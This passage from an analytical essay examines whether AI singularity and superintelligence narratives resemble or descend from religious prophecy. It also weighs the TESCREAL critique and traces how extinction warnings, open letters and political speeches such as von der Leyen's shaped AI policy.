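Writers who compare the singularity to a religious prophecy make at least three separate claims. Some say that stories about it resemble religious stories, some that they descend from religious stories, and some that people believe them on faith. Anyone can check for a resemblance by comparing the texts. Showing descent requires evidence of how the ideas passed from one group of people to another, and showing faith requires evidence of how believers react when the facts contradict their beliefs. A story could resemble the Book of Revelation without being derived from it, and people could have good evidence for a story with religious roots.

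### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science that promises salvation through intelligent machines, mainly books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) adds that the ancient writers thought God had planned the change and would bring it about soon.

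Kurzweil's work has a counterpart to each of these elements. For Kurzweil, the problem with the present world is the human body, which makes people slow to learn and quick to forget, and kills them within a few decades. The singularity is the break with that world, and the law of accelerating returns takes the place of God's plan in making the break inevitable. In the new world, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns "dumb" matter into something that thinks. People may have robot bodies or none; Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". He also expects computers to simulate the dead well enough to count as bringing them back. Geraci points out that Kurzweil calls this a "spiritual quest" and has written about the need for a new religion.

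The comparison with apocalyptic religion is weakest on the break in history. In an apocalypse, God interrupts history, while Kurzweil expects an already measurable trend to continue. Geraci also emphasizes uploading, or copying a mind into a machine, whereas Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that people will keep their biological brains and add to them.

Vinge also writes with urgency, calling the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "imminent". But he didn't complain about the body, and he thought nobody could describe the world that would follow, whereas Revelation describes the new Jerusalem down to its gates. Bostrom gives no date and promises no salvation. He thinks people can avoid disaster if they solve the control problem in time, so his warning is more like Jonah's, which led the people of Nineveh to repent and survive, than like the prophecy in Revelation.

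*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) fits warnings about superintelligence into six steps: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue by the researcher who solves alignment, and a utopia. To fill all six, Thelot has to combine the views of people who disagree with one another, taking the threat from Yudkowsky and Bostrom and the utopia from the optimists.

The six steps also fit an asteroid, which Thelot uses as an example of both the threat and the rescue. Astronomers' warnings about a real asteroid on course for Earth would match the pattern just as well, so the similarities don't support Thelot's conclusion that warnings about AI matter less for policy.

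Thelot makes a better argument by citing Wikipedia's list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, all of them wrong so far. That record is a fair reason to start sceptical, but most of the predictions were religious and gave no physical mechanism to examine. The list also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

### Did the stories come from Christianity?

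Geraci thinks the wish to upload minds clearly arises from the apocalyptic tradition. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers, and when Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. He argues that Japanese people have tended to welcome robots as partners, while Western authors have looked to them for a way to escape the body.

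This is roughly what one would expect if religion shapes what people want from machines. However, Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci says researchers need considerably more data. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted uploading from studying ancient Christianity.

*Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an excerpt from a later book by Geraci, traces technology's promise of salvation back to medieval Europe, where apocalyptic thinking was common. It doesn't show how those ideas reached Kurzweil. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil granted that his forecast has apparent similarities to religion, but wrote that he began studying technology trends to work out when to launch his inventions, not to find an alternative to faith. People aren't always reliable about where their hopes come from, so his account doesn't settle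 whether religion influenced him. But people in every culture fear death, and they could arrive at the same hope independently.

Some people in the industry also suspect a religious origin. Christianity Today quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that he sometimes attributes much of the excitement about AGI to "misplaced religious impulses" in people who grew up without religion. This is an impression, but his position in the industry probably makes it an informed one.

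I think the promise of immortality plausibly descends from religion, but the idea of an intelligence explosion probably does not. I. J. Good derived that idea from the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and someone with no concept of heaven could follow his argument.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

Beth Singler studied how people talk about AI in religious terms online. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020), she collected 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 containing the title phrase. The most popular came from a Twitter executive, who had overheard a driver for the ride service Lyft say, "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." Lyft's software matches drivers with passengers, and the drivers can't see how. Other people used the phrase when YouTube recommended their videos or Spotify chose songs they liked. Only seven tweets in the same period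 complained of being "cursed by the algorithm".

Singler's counts show that 26 of the tweets contained something specifically religious besides the phrase itself, such as a mention of altars or prayer. Many were jokes. She argues that jokes and metaphors can still influence belief, and that online conversation can help new religious movements seem legitimate. She doesn't claim that the phrase was spreading, and the tweets are about software that ranks videos and assigns work, not about superintelligence. They are good evidence that people use religious words when a powerful system is hard to understand, but they don't show much about what people believe.

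A few groups make AI part of an actual religion. Giulio Prisco, a founder of the Turing Church, writes that people will "find Gods, build Gods, become Gods, and resurrect the dead". Epstein reports in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church devoted to AI, closed it in 2021 and relaunched it in 2023.

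Most transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, dislike comparisons with religion. Yudkowsky imagined an AI called the Sysop, short for "systems operator", that would run the world on people's behalf. Mitchell Howe, who wrote a guide to the idea in 2002, denied that the Sysop was a god. He argued that it would not ask for worship, had not created the universe, would take orders from mortals, and might never exist.

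Singler also questions the common explanation that AI fills a space God has left empty. That explanation assumes that religion is disappearing, which many sociologists dispute, and that people are religious only because they need something.

### The charge of faith

The best-known version of the charge is a joke in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds" (*Singularity*, SF Encyclopedia). The Rapture is the belief, common among American evangelicals, that Christ will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. In the novel, the people who believed in the singularity turn out to be right. Charlie Stross and Cory Doctorow later titled a novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In an online discussion of that book, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross said that MacLeod had picked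 up the phrase somewhere else, so its original author is unknown.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the charge seriously. His *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) described beliefs among his colleagues that he called "cybernetic totalism". They thought that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. They also thought that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, and that faster hardware will make software better as well as quicker. They expected computers to overwhelm people very soon, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this expectation an eschatology, a doctrine about the final events of history, and objected that it treats history as predestined.

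But Lanier also gave a technical reason to doubt it. By 2000, his laptop took all night to index its files for searching, though a much slower laptop had needed only about an hour ten years earlier. This was partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. He thought software was too fragile for better chips alone to turn computers into brilliant engineers. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge, Kurzweil accepted at least one of Lanier's six objections, the one about subjective experience.

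Whether software improves is a factual question that can be tested, unlike most articles of faith, and language models have greatly weakened Lanier's side of it. Lanier admitted to a faith of his own, since he chose to believe that computers don't deserve empathy but could not prove it.

The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit and treated the singularity as a harmless joke. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) explains that ChatGPT and the alliance between technology billionaires and Donald Trump changed his mind. He now thinks the "cult" is dangerous because it is rich and politically connected, and because its members offer more AI as the answer to problems that AI makes worse.

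Those are serious complaints about power, but they don't show that the singularity movement is a cult. Cults usually isolate their members from critics, whereas the summit's organizers put Horgan on stage as the "token skeptic". Horgan also overstates his evidence against Kurzweil. He writes that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, yet new immunotherapies have allowed many people with advanced melanoma to live years longer.

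Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) notes that knowledge of the end traditionally came through revelation, and criticizes both camps in the AI debate for dealing in secrets and the unknowable. The criticism fits executives who hint at what unreleased models can do, but not Kurzweil's charts or Bostrom's premises, which anyone can check.

Kurzweil's main reply to his critics is that he argues from data. According to Geraci, he thinks people who doubt him assume history is linear when it is exponential. The reply is strong for computing power per dollar, which he has measured, but weaker for machine intelligence, which needs more than fast chips. It fails for the claim that an uploaded copy of a person would be that person. No trend in computing could show this, so "faith" seems a fair word for that part of the forecast.

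Defenders can say that a forecast's resemblance to religion does not make it wrong, and that rejecting it for its religious roots would be the genetic fallacy. Critics can answer that forecasters often revise their dates but never give up the forecast. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine observed that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, the year he forecasts for the singularity, and would need either luck or some of the medical progress he predicts to live that long.

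Postponing the predicted date of the singularity can be rational. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that the singularity will never happen and spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the next 20 years. If 15 years pass without it, only 20 of those 80 percentage points remain. That equals the 20 points for "never", so the forecaster should now put "never" at 50 percent. A forecaster who has learned nothing else should therefore move the date back and also become less confident that the singularity will happen at all. Someone who moves the date but stays just as confident, without new evidence, is treating the forecast as an article of faith.

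Musk moved his date for AGI from 2025 to 2026 and sounded no less sure, though AI had improved in the meantime, which was a reason for confidence. Kurzweil hasn't changed his dates. If 2029 passes without human-level AI, his response will be much better evidence of whether his belief rests on faith than any comparison of texts.

### What people do with a belief about the end

Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, is more interested in what such beliefs lead people to do. In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, an essay TIME published in August, Bucar (2026) argues that technology leaders' eschatologies shape how they develop AI behind closed doors. She defines an eschatology as any set of beliefs about where things are heading and what that requires of people now, including political optimism on the left or the right. By this definition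 nearly everyone has an eschatology, so counting as one doesn't make belief in the singularity a religion.

Her argument about conduct is convincing up to a point. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board because they expected AGI, and Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they feared who would build it first. But people who share a belief about where AI is heading can act in opposite ways. Amodei and Yudkowsky both think AI could be catastrophic, yet Amodei builds it and Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes a 20-year-old man who feared extinction from AI and now faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder, over an attack on Altman. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Knowing what people think is coming helps predict what they will build, but so does knowing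 whom they trust and what they consider permissible.

### Leo XIV and Peter Thiel

The Catholic Church treats the promise of going beyond humanity as a rival to its own promise. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives" and contrasts them with "the authentic 'more than human'", which it identifies with grace. Christians are taught that grace is a gift from God, so nobody can engineer it. LaPresse's *Risk of new forms of dehumanisation, we must urgently remain human* (2026) quotes the pope's claim that no machine will ever replace humanity "in its splendour".

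The encyclical doesn't reject technology. Leo wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means preventing it from dominating people and freeing it from monopolies, according to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*. On 30 October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He also called for institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles for AI into practice.

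Peter Thiel uses Christian prophecy to argue against such control. Michael Christensen's article *Antichrist or Armageddon?* is named after the choice Thiel presents (Christensen). Armageddon is the final battle in Revelation, and Thiel uses the word for catastrophes such as nuclear war or runaway AI. The Antichrist is the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule before Christ returns. Thiel thinks such a ruler would gain power by promising to protect people from Armageddon, so he is more afraid of a world government that stops dangerous science than of the science itself. The Washington Post reported that in private lectures in 2025 he named Yudkowsky, with whom he had started the Singularity Summit, as an example of the kind of person the Antichrist would be.

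Thiel worries that an authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere could abuse that power. This worry doesn't depend on his theology, and people who fear superintelligence need an answer to it. The theology makes it harder to discuss, because no evidence could show that a proposed safeguard is not the Antichrist's work. Christians also disagree about the policy, since Leo wants the international institutions that Thiel fears.

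## Does a shared ideology drive the pursuit of superintelligence?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue that companies are trying to build AGI largely because of an ideology with roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They made the case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the online journal First Monday. TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") stands for seven outlooks:

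- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits.
- Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and stood for perpetual progress and self-transformation.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that the singularity is coming and will help to bring about a world of abundance.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, expects people to merge with technology, upload their minds and spread through the universe.
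- Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, whose members try to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, according to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their argument has four premises:

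1. The seven outlooks share people and ideas.
2. They inherit assumptions from twentieth-century eugenics.
3. They motivate the attempt to build AGI.
4. That attempt is already causing harm.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Gebru and Torres could be right about the harm, for instance, and wrong about eugenics.

### The same people, opposite plans

The overlap in people is easy to document. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism in the early 2010s. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and helped found two institutes that study existential risk. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a Truthdig article written before the paper came out, Torres compares the outlooks to suburbs that have sprawled into one another.

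But some of the overlap comes from the definitions. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations of transhumanism, so four of the seven letters stand for roughly one outlook. Torres also counts anyone linked to more than one outlook as a "TESCREAList". An effective altruist who donates to malaria charities and spends time on LessWrong would qualify, even if they had no wish to live forever and no interest in AGI.

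Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres often confuses the premises behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. They can argue with each other because both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats: a medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in voting, but that would not tell the peasant which one wanted to cut taxes.

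Torres thinks the "doomers" and the "accelerationists" share a worldview. Both hope for a posthuman civilization among the stars, and they disagree mainly about whether AGI will destroy humanity first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgment that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

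This is a fair answer, but it makes the ideology a worse explanation of what people do. Suppose two people value a successful AGI at plus 100 and extinction at minus 100. One puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and so expects to gain 90 from building AGI, while the other puts it at 95 percent and expects to lose 90. They have the same values and disagree only about a fact, yet one will want to build AGI and the other will want to ban it.

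James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticize the acronym from the left. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they share some of the objections to Silicon Valley's elites but accuse Gebru and Torres of thinking like conspiracy theorists. They argue that each of the seven outlooks has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore, and that condemning them all discourages people from thinking about new technology when they badly need to. They disputed the acronym again in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

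Calling the argument a conspiracy theory goes too far, because it relies mostly on public statements and known investments and doesn't require a secret plan. The existence of progressive transhumanists is a better objection. Hughes has long argued for a social democratic transhumanism, and in 2014 a dozen futurists wrote a declaration that linked transhumanism to causes such as reproductive and disability rights. People can evidently want both to go beyond biology and to have equality. But just over a hundred individuals and organizations endorsed the declaration, and Torres is mainly worried about influence. Musk and Thiel have far more influence than the progressives do.

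### Julian Huxley and the inheritance from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide modern eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change human traits within a single generation.

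The main link between eugenics and transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to an article on the site Seen and Unseen, Huxley thought nobody who looked at eugenic policy from the perspective of evolution could really object to it. His work contains all the major concerns of today's transhumanists, according to the same article, but Max More, who says he founded the philosophy of transhumanism, does not credit him. So there is better evidence that today's transhumanism resembles Huxley's ideas than that it descends directly from them.

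Even if transhumanism descended from eugenics, that would not show that transhumanists share the eugenicists' aims. Galton developed the statistical idea of correlation as well as eugenics, and people now use correlation with no thought of eugenics. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* similarly objects that a critic can discredit any idea by grouping it with bad ones. The TESCREAL grouping is less arbitrary than that because the seven outlooks overlap, but evidence against one doesn't automatically count against the other six.

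Gebru and Torres do give evidence about recent attitudes. In 1996 Bostrom used a racial slur in an email to an Extropian mailing list and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologized and repudiated the email in 2023, but Torres objects that he never specifically withdrew the claim. In 2002 Bostrom listed higher birth rates among less intellectually talented people as a possible existential risk, though he added that IQ scores had been rising. Torres also cites a former effective altruist's report that the movement's leaders tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

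This evidence reflects badly on Bostrom and some leaders of effective altruism, but it does not show that such attitudes are "pervasive", which would take a survey of ordinary members. It also does not explain how prejudice about people would lead to a plan to build machines. The most plausible connection is the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it is better. Bostrom and Good both rely on something like this, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which a chess program can partly meet, does not rank anyone's worth.

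In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build on the argument to argue that the humanity these outlooks promise to liberate does not include black and marginalized people. Researchers could test that charge without relying on the history of eugenics, by looking at whom AI systems harm and who sets the priorities for making them safe.

### Did the ideology start the race?

The best evidence for Gebru and Torres's argument comes from the early history of the AI laboratories. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, and Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* a few months before he proposed OpenAI. Torres adds that Altman signed up with a company that preserves brains for possible uploading, and that he gave $180 million to another that hopes to prolong human life. Musk called a book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

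In the Truthdig article, Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google were "of course driven by the profit motive" but called the ideology equally important. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres treated the ideology as the root cause of the race, which "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

Brennan replies that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these outlooks, but cites no survey. Gebru and Torres accept that some researchers do not hold these views, but say the ideologies drive the race anyway. Both claims can be true, because a few founders who believe in AGI can hire thousands of engineers who want an interesting job and a good salary.

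A bigger problem for them is that AI researchers were aiming at human-level machine intelligence decades before the Extropians organized in the late 1980s. They already had that aim in 1955, when they proposed the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. The bundle therefore cannot explain why people first wanted to build such machines, though it may well explain why some investors were ready to pay for the attempt in 2010.

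Longtermism is also a poor explanation for the hurry. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom compared the loss from delaying humanity's spread into space with the loss from never getting there. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses only 1 percent of it. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that reasoning, a longtermist who thinks AGI might kill everyone should gladly wait a few decades for safer methods.

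In 2022 Musk shared this paper on Twitter with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written", and in 2023 he founded xAI. If his reason was that competitors would not have waited, competition explains his decision better than longtermism does.

Critics sometimes stretch the word "longtermist" to cover any grand claim about AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies it to Andreessen's argument that slowing AI down will cost lives. Andreessen's examples were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, all of which kill people now, so someone with no interest in the far future could make the same argument.

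### Systems nobody can fully test

Engineers can test a program that looks for tumours in X-rays by giving it X-rays with a known diagnosis, but they cannot test a system meant to do any task this way, because nobody can list everything it might do. Gebru and Torres conclude in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They want researchers to build tools with a clear purpose instead.

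They also object to the energy large models use and to training data too vast for developers to document properly. They say that describing AI as humanlike helps companies avoid blame for exploiting workers and deceiving users, and that companies use the language of safety to present themselves as humanity's guardians while selling unsafe products.

The argument about testing is the strongest part of the paper. Developers can test a general model for particular uses, but users will find others, and the model may do things that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. But this argument does not depend on eugenics or on anyone's hopes for space. A company that wanted only to make money from an all-purpose chatbot would have the same problem, so persuading executives to give up transhumanism would not make a chatbot safer.

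Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and may want it to be permanent. Yudkowsky wants much the same thing, so someone can reject the whole bundle of ideologies and still agree with him about what to do.

### Growth without limit

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that plans for superintelligence, immortality and cities in space share a belief in technological salvation. He says this belief reduces every problem to a technical one, offers an escape from all limits, including death, and suits people whose fortunes depend on growth. If humanity's survival requires endless expansion, a billionaire who expands a company seems to benefit everyone. Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, similarly thinks these outlooks won over powerful people by casting those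 people as "heroic saviours of humanity".

Endless growth runs into physical limits sooner than it may seem. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. If that rose by 3 percent a year, they would need the entire output of the Sun in a little over a thousand years. Economies can grow without using more energy, so this does not rule out getting richer for much longer, but it is a reason not to take the "forever" literally.

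Becker's account is better at explaining why the visions attract rich people than where the visions came from. It is easier to defend than Gebru and Torres's argument because it doesn't depend on a link to eugenics. His objections to the technology itself are separate from this account.

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster, had described a similar mixture in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They thought Silicon Valley had combined the hippies' wish for personal freedom with the entrepreneurs' faith in markets. People who held both views expected computers to free everyone and thought governments would only get in the way. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money had paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet, and that poor and black Californians were not sharing in the new freedom. They called the Extropians a cult that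 dreamed of leaving the body behind and becoming living machines.

The essay appeared 28 years before Andreessen's manifesto but describes it well. It fits Altman and Amodei less well, because both now ask governments for rules. Fear of superintelligence seems to have moved them away from the older Californian view that the state should stay out.

### Institutes and the press

Grba (2025), a Belgrade artist and scholar, argues in the conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries* that institutes studying AI's dangers favour AI companies and help them promote speculative claims. Eager journalists, he says, then spread these claims further and make them more sensational. He focuses on existential risk studies and effective altruism, and says both owe much of their popularity and funding to how well their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

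Research on AI risks has received large grants, including about $412 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy between 2012 and 2024. But Grba wrongly lists Musk among the foundation's main funders, when most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz. Funding also does not prove that the institutes serve the companies. The Future of Life Institute has taken Musk's money, yet in 2023 it published an open letter asking the leading companies to pause.

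He gives no count of news coverage to support his claim about the media. Existing counts suggest that the claim fits Time's covers better than it fits daily newspapers.

Grba also misreads Bostrom, who says only that software with a fixed goal might seek power as a means to that goal. Grba sees no reason to believe that such software would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom does not claim that it would.

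Grba's best example of harm is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", in which Bostrom imagines a future technology that would let almost anyone destroy civilization. One possible defence he describes is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officers could stop an attack before it happened. Bostrom was asking what such a world might require, but Grba reasonably worries that authoritarian governments could use the idea now, even if the destructive technology is never invented.

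### What competition, profit and curiosity leave unexplained

Competition explains why a laboratory keeps going once others have joined the race, but not why anyone founded a laboratory in 2010, when few investors cared about AI. Profit explains why Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its products. It explains less well why OpenAI started as a nonprofit, or why DeepMind insisted on an ethics board when Zuckerberg was offering more money without one. Scientific ambition can explain the wish to build a thinking machine, but most ambitious scientists do not believe that whoever succeeds first may decide humanity's future.

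Belief in the forecasts fills these gaps in the explanation. The founders expected AGI within their lifetimes, thought it would be enormously powerful, and trusted themselves with it more than they trusted Google or one another. Someone could believe all of that without wanting to live forever, settle other galaxies or genetically improve people, so most of the TESCREAL bundle explains little more.

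Ideology also affects how leaders justify the work. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two corporate essays that present AGI as where history was already heading. In one, Altman divides the past into ages and presents the "Intelligence Age" as the next. A reader could easily forget that the technology also depended on particular people deciding to pay for it.

In the mid-2010s Facebook had money, ambitious scientists and strong competitors, but unlike DeepMind and OpenAI it did not make AGI its purpose. Zuckerberg announced superintelligence as Meta's goal only in 2025, after his competitors had done so. Belief probably explains why the first laboratories pursued AGI, but by 2025 competition was enough to draw in Zuckerberg, who had been a sceptic.

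## Have these narratives changed where money goes and what laws say?

Forecasting a technology can help bring it about, an effect sociologists call performativity. Sociologists of expectations, who study how promises about a technology affect its development, describe a process that usually starts with a bold promise. The promise attracts money and allies, who then expect results, and rivals who would have ignored the idea have to respond in case it works. Over time, developing the technology comes to seem necessary rather than optional.

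Suppose a laboratory could build AGI in ten years with its present budget and in five with twice as much. A forecast of either five or ten years could then come true because investors believed it. They would double the budget if they expected AGI in five years and leave it unchanged if they expected it in ten. This works only if money is what limits the laboratory, because belief can't make a failing method work. A warning, by contrast, may look mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the disaster.

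The evidence that forecasts of superintelligence have changed laws and budgets varies in strength. In some cases the influence is documented, because a politician quoted a warning or the same organization worked on both the warning and the bill. In others it is only plausible, because the people involved knew the forecast but had other reasons to act. In the weakest cases, the only evidence is that the law or spending came after the forecast.

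### Four countries, one story

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) examined 14 policy documents and speeches from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all of them from 2017 to 2020. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable revolution and warned that countries that fell behind would lose wealth and security. Germany's government wrote in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow". The four governments also described the outcome as uncertain, which gave national leaders a reason to step in. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, since leaders have little to decide if the revolution is unstoppable.

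The governments wanted very different things from AI. China's plan described systems that would detect changes in public mood and help keep order. The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American business, France emphasized medicine and the environment, and Germany emphasized manufacturing. The shared story may therefore have had more influence on whether governments spent money than on what they bought.

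Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the spending then becomes hard to reverse, because projects and institutions form around it and politicians who promised a revolution lose face if they withdraw. This is reasonable, but they studied what governments wrote. They did not track the spending afterwards or compare these countries with one whose government told no such story. The strategies are also much more about factories, hospitals and armies than superintelligence. They show how a forecast could become policy, but they do not show that Vinge's, Kurzweil's or Bostrom's forecasts did.

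### Three open statements

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter draws on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which it cites in its notes. But the signatories also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs, and the notes cite a paper by Gebru, Bender and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models.

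Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories of the letter, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Some early names were false, and the Future of Life Institute said people had maliciously added them after the letter leaked. The total later reached 31,810.

Gebru and Bender objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were already doing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

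That May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much more modest appeal, a single sentence stating that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as signatories, and notes that no leaders from Meta signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The statement proposed no policy, so the head of a laboratory could sign it without changing the laboratory's work.

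Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, answered the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by writing that societies can manage several risks at once, "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'" (CNN, 2023). Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object instead that politicians took the statement for the agreed view of experts. Less than two weeks after it appeared, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and cited the scientists' warning as a reason, so its influence on what he said is documented. But AI experts disagree about whether AGI will transform society at all, and Fisher and Severini think the disagreement is mostly about how technology changes history, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority.

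The third statement was the most demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute later reported 134,015 signatures. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 sentence but were not among the signatories at the launch.

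Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". The condition is also difficult to meet, because scientists may be unable to agree that a superintelligence is controllable before one exists. People who expect extinction would answer that this difficulty is a good reason not to build one.

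The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used a poll to argue that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) summarizes the poll, which found that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The other 95 percent did not necessarily oppose a race, because some may have wanted a regulated one. The 64 percent who wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe are better evidence for Tegmark's statement.

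### Von der Leyen quotes the sentence

The clearest case of borrowing came on 13 September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the extinction sentence word for word to the European Parliament and attributed it to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts. Three days earlier, in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (von der Leyen, 2023), she had called it "telling" that even the makers of AI wanted political leaders to regulate it. She was using the developers' authority to support a policy she already had.

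In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) asked legislators to finish the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as soon as possible. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the sentence about extinction existed, so that sentence cannot have prompted the law. Negotiators later added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The extinction warnings plausibly influenced that addition, but ChatGPT had also shown legislators that the original proposal left out a kind of system millions of people were using.

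Von der Leyen, who quoted a warning of extinction from AI in her speech, also called for an international panel of scientists to study the technology's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that assesses climate change. The only new measure she announced in her passage on AI would help more companies build it by letting start-ups train their models on Europe's supercomputers.

### What California's bill required

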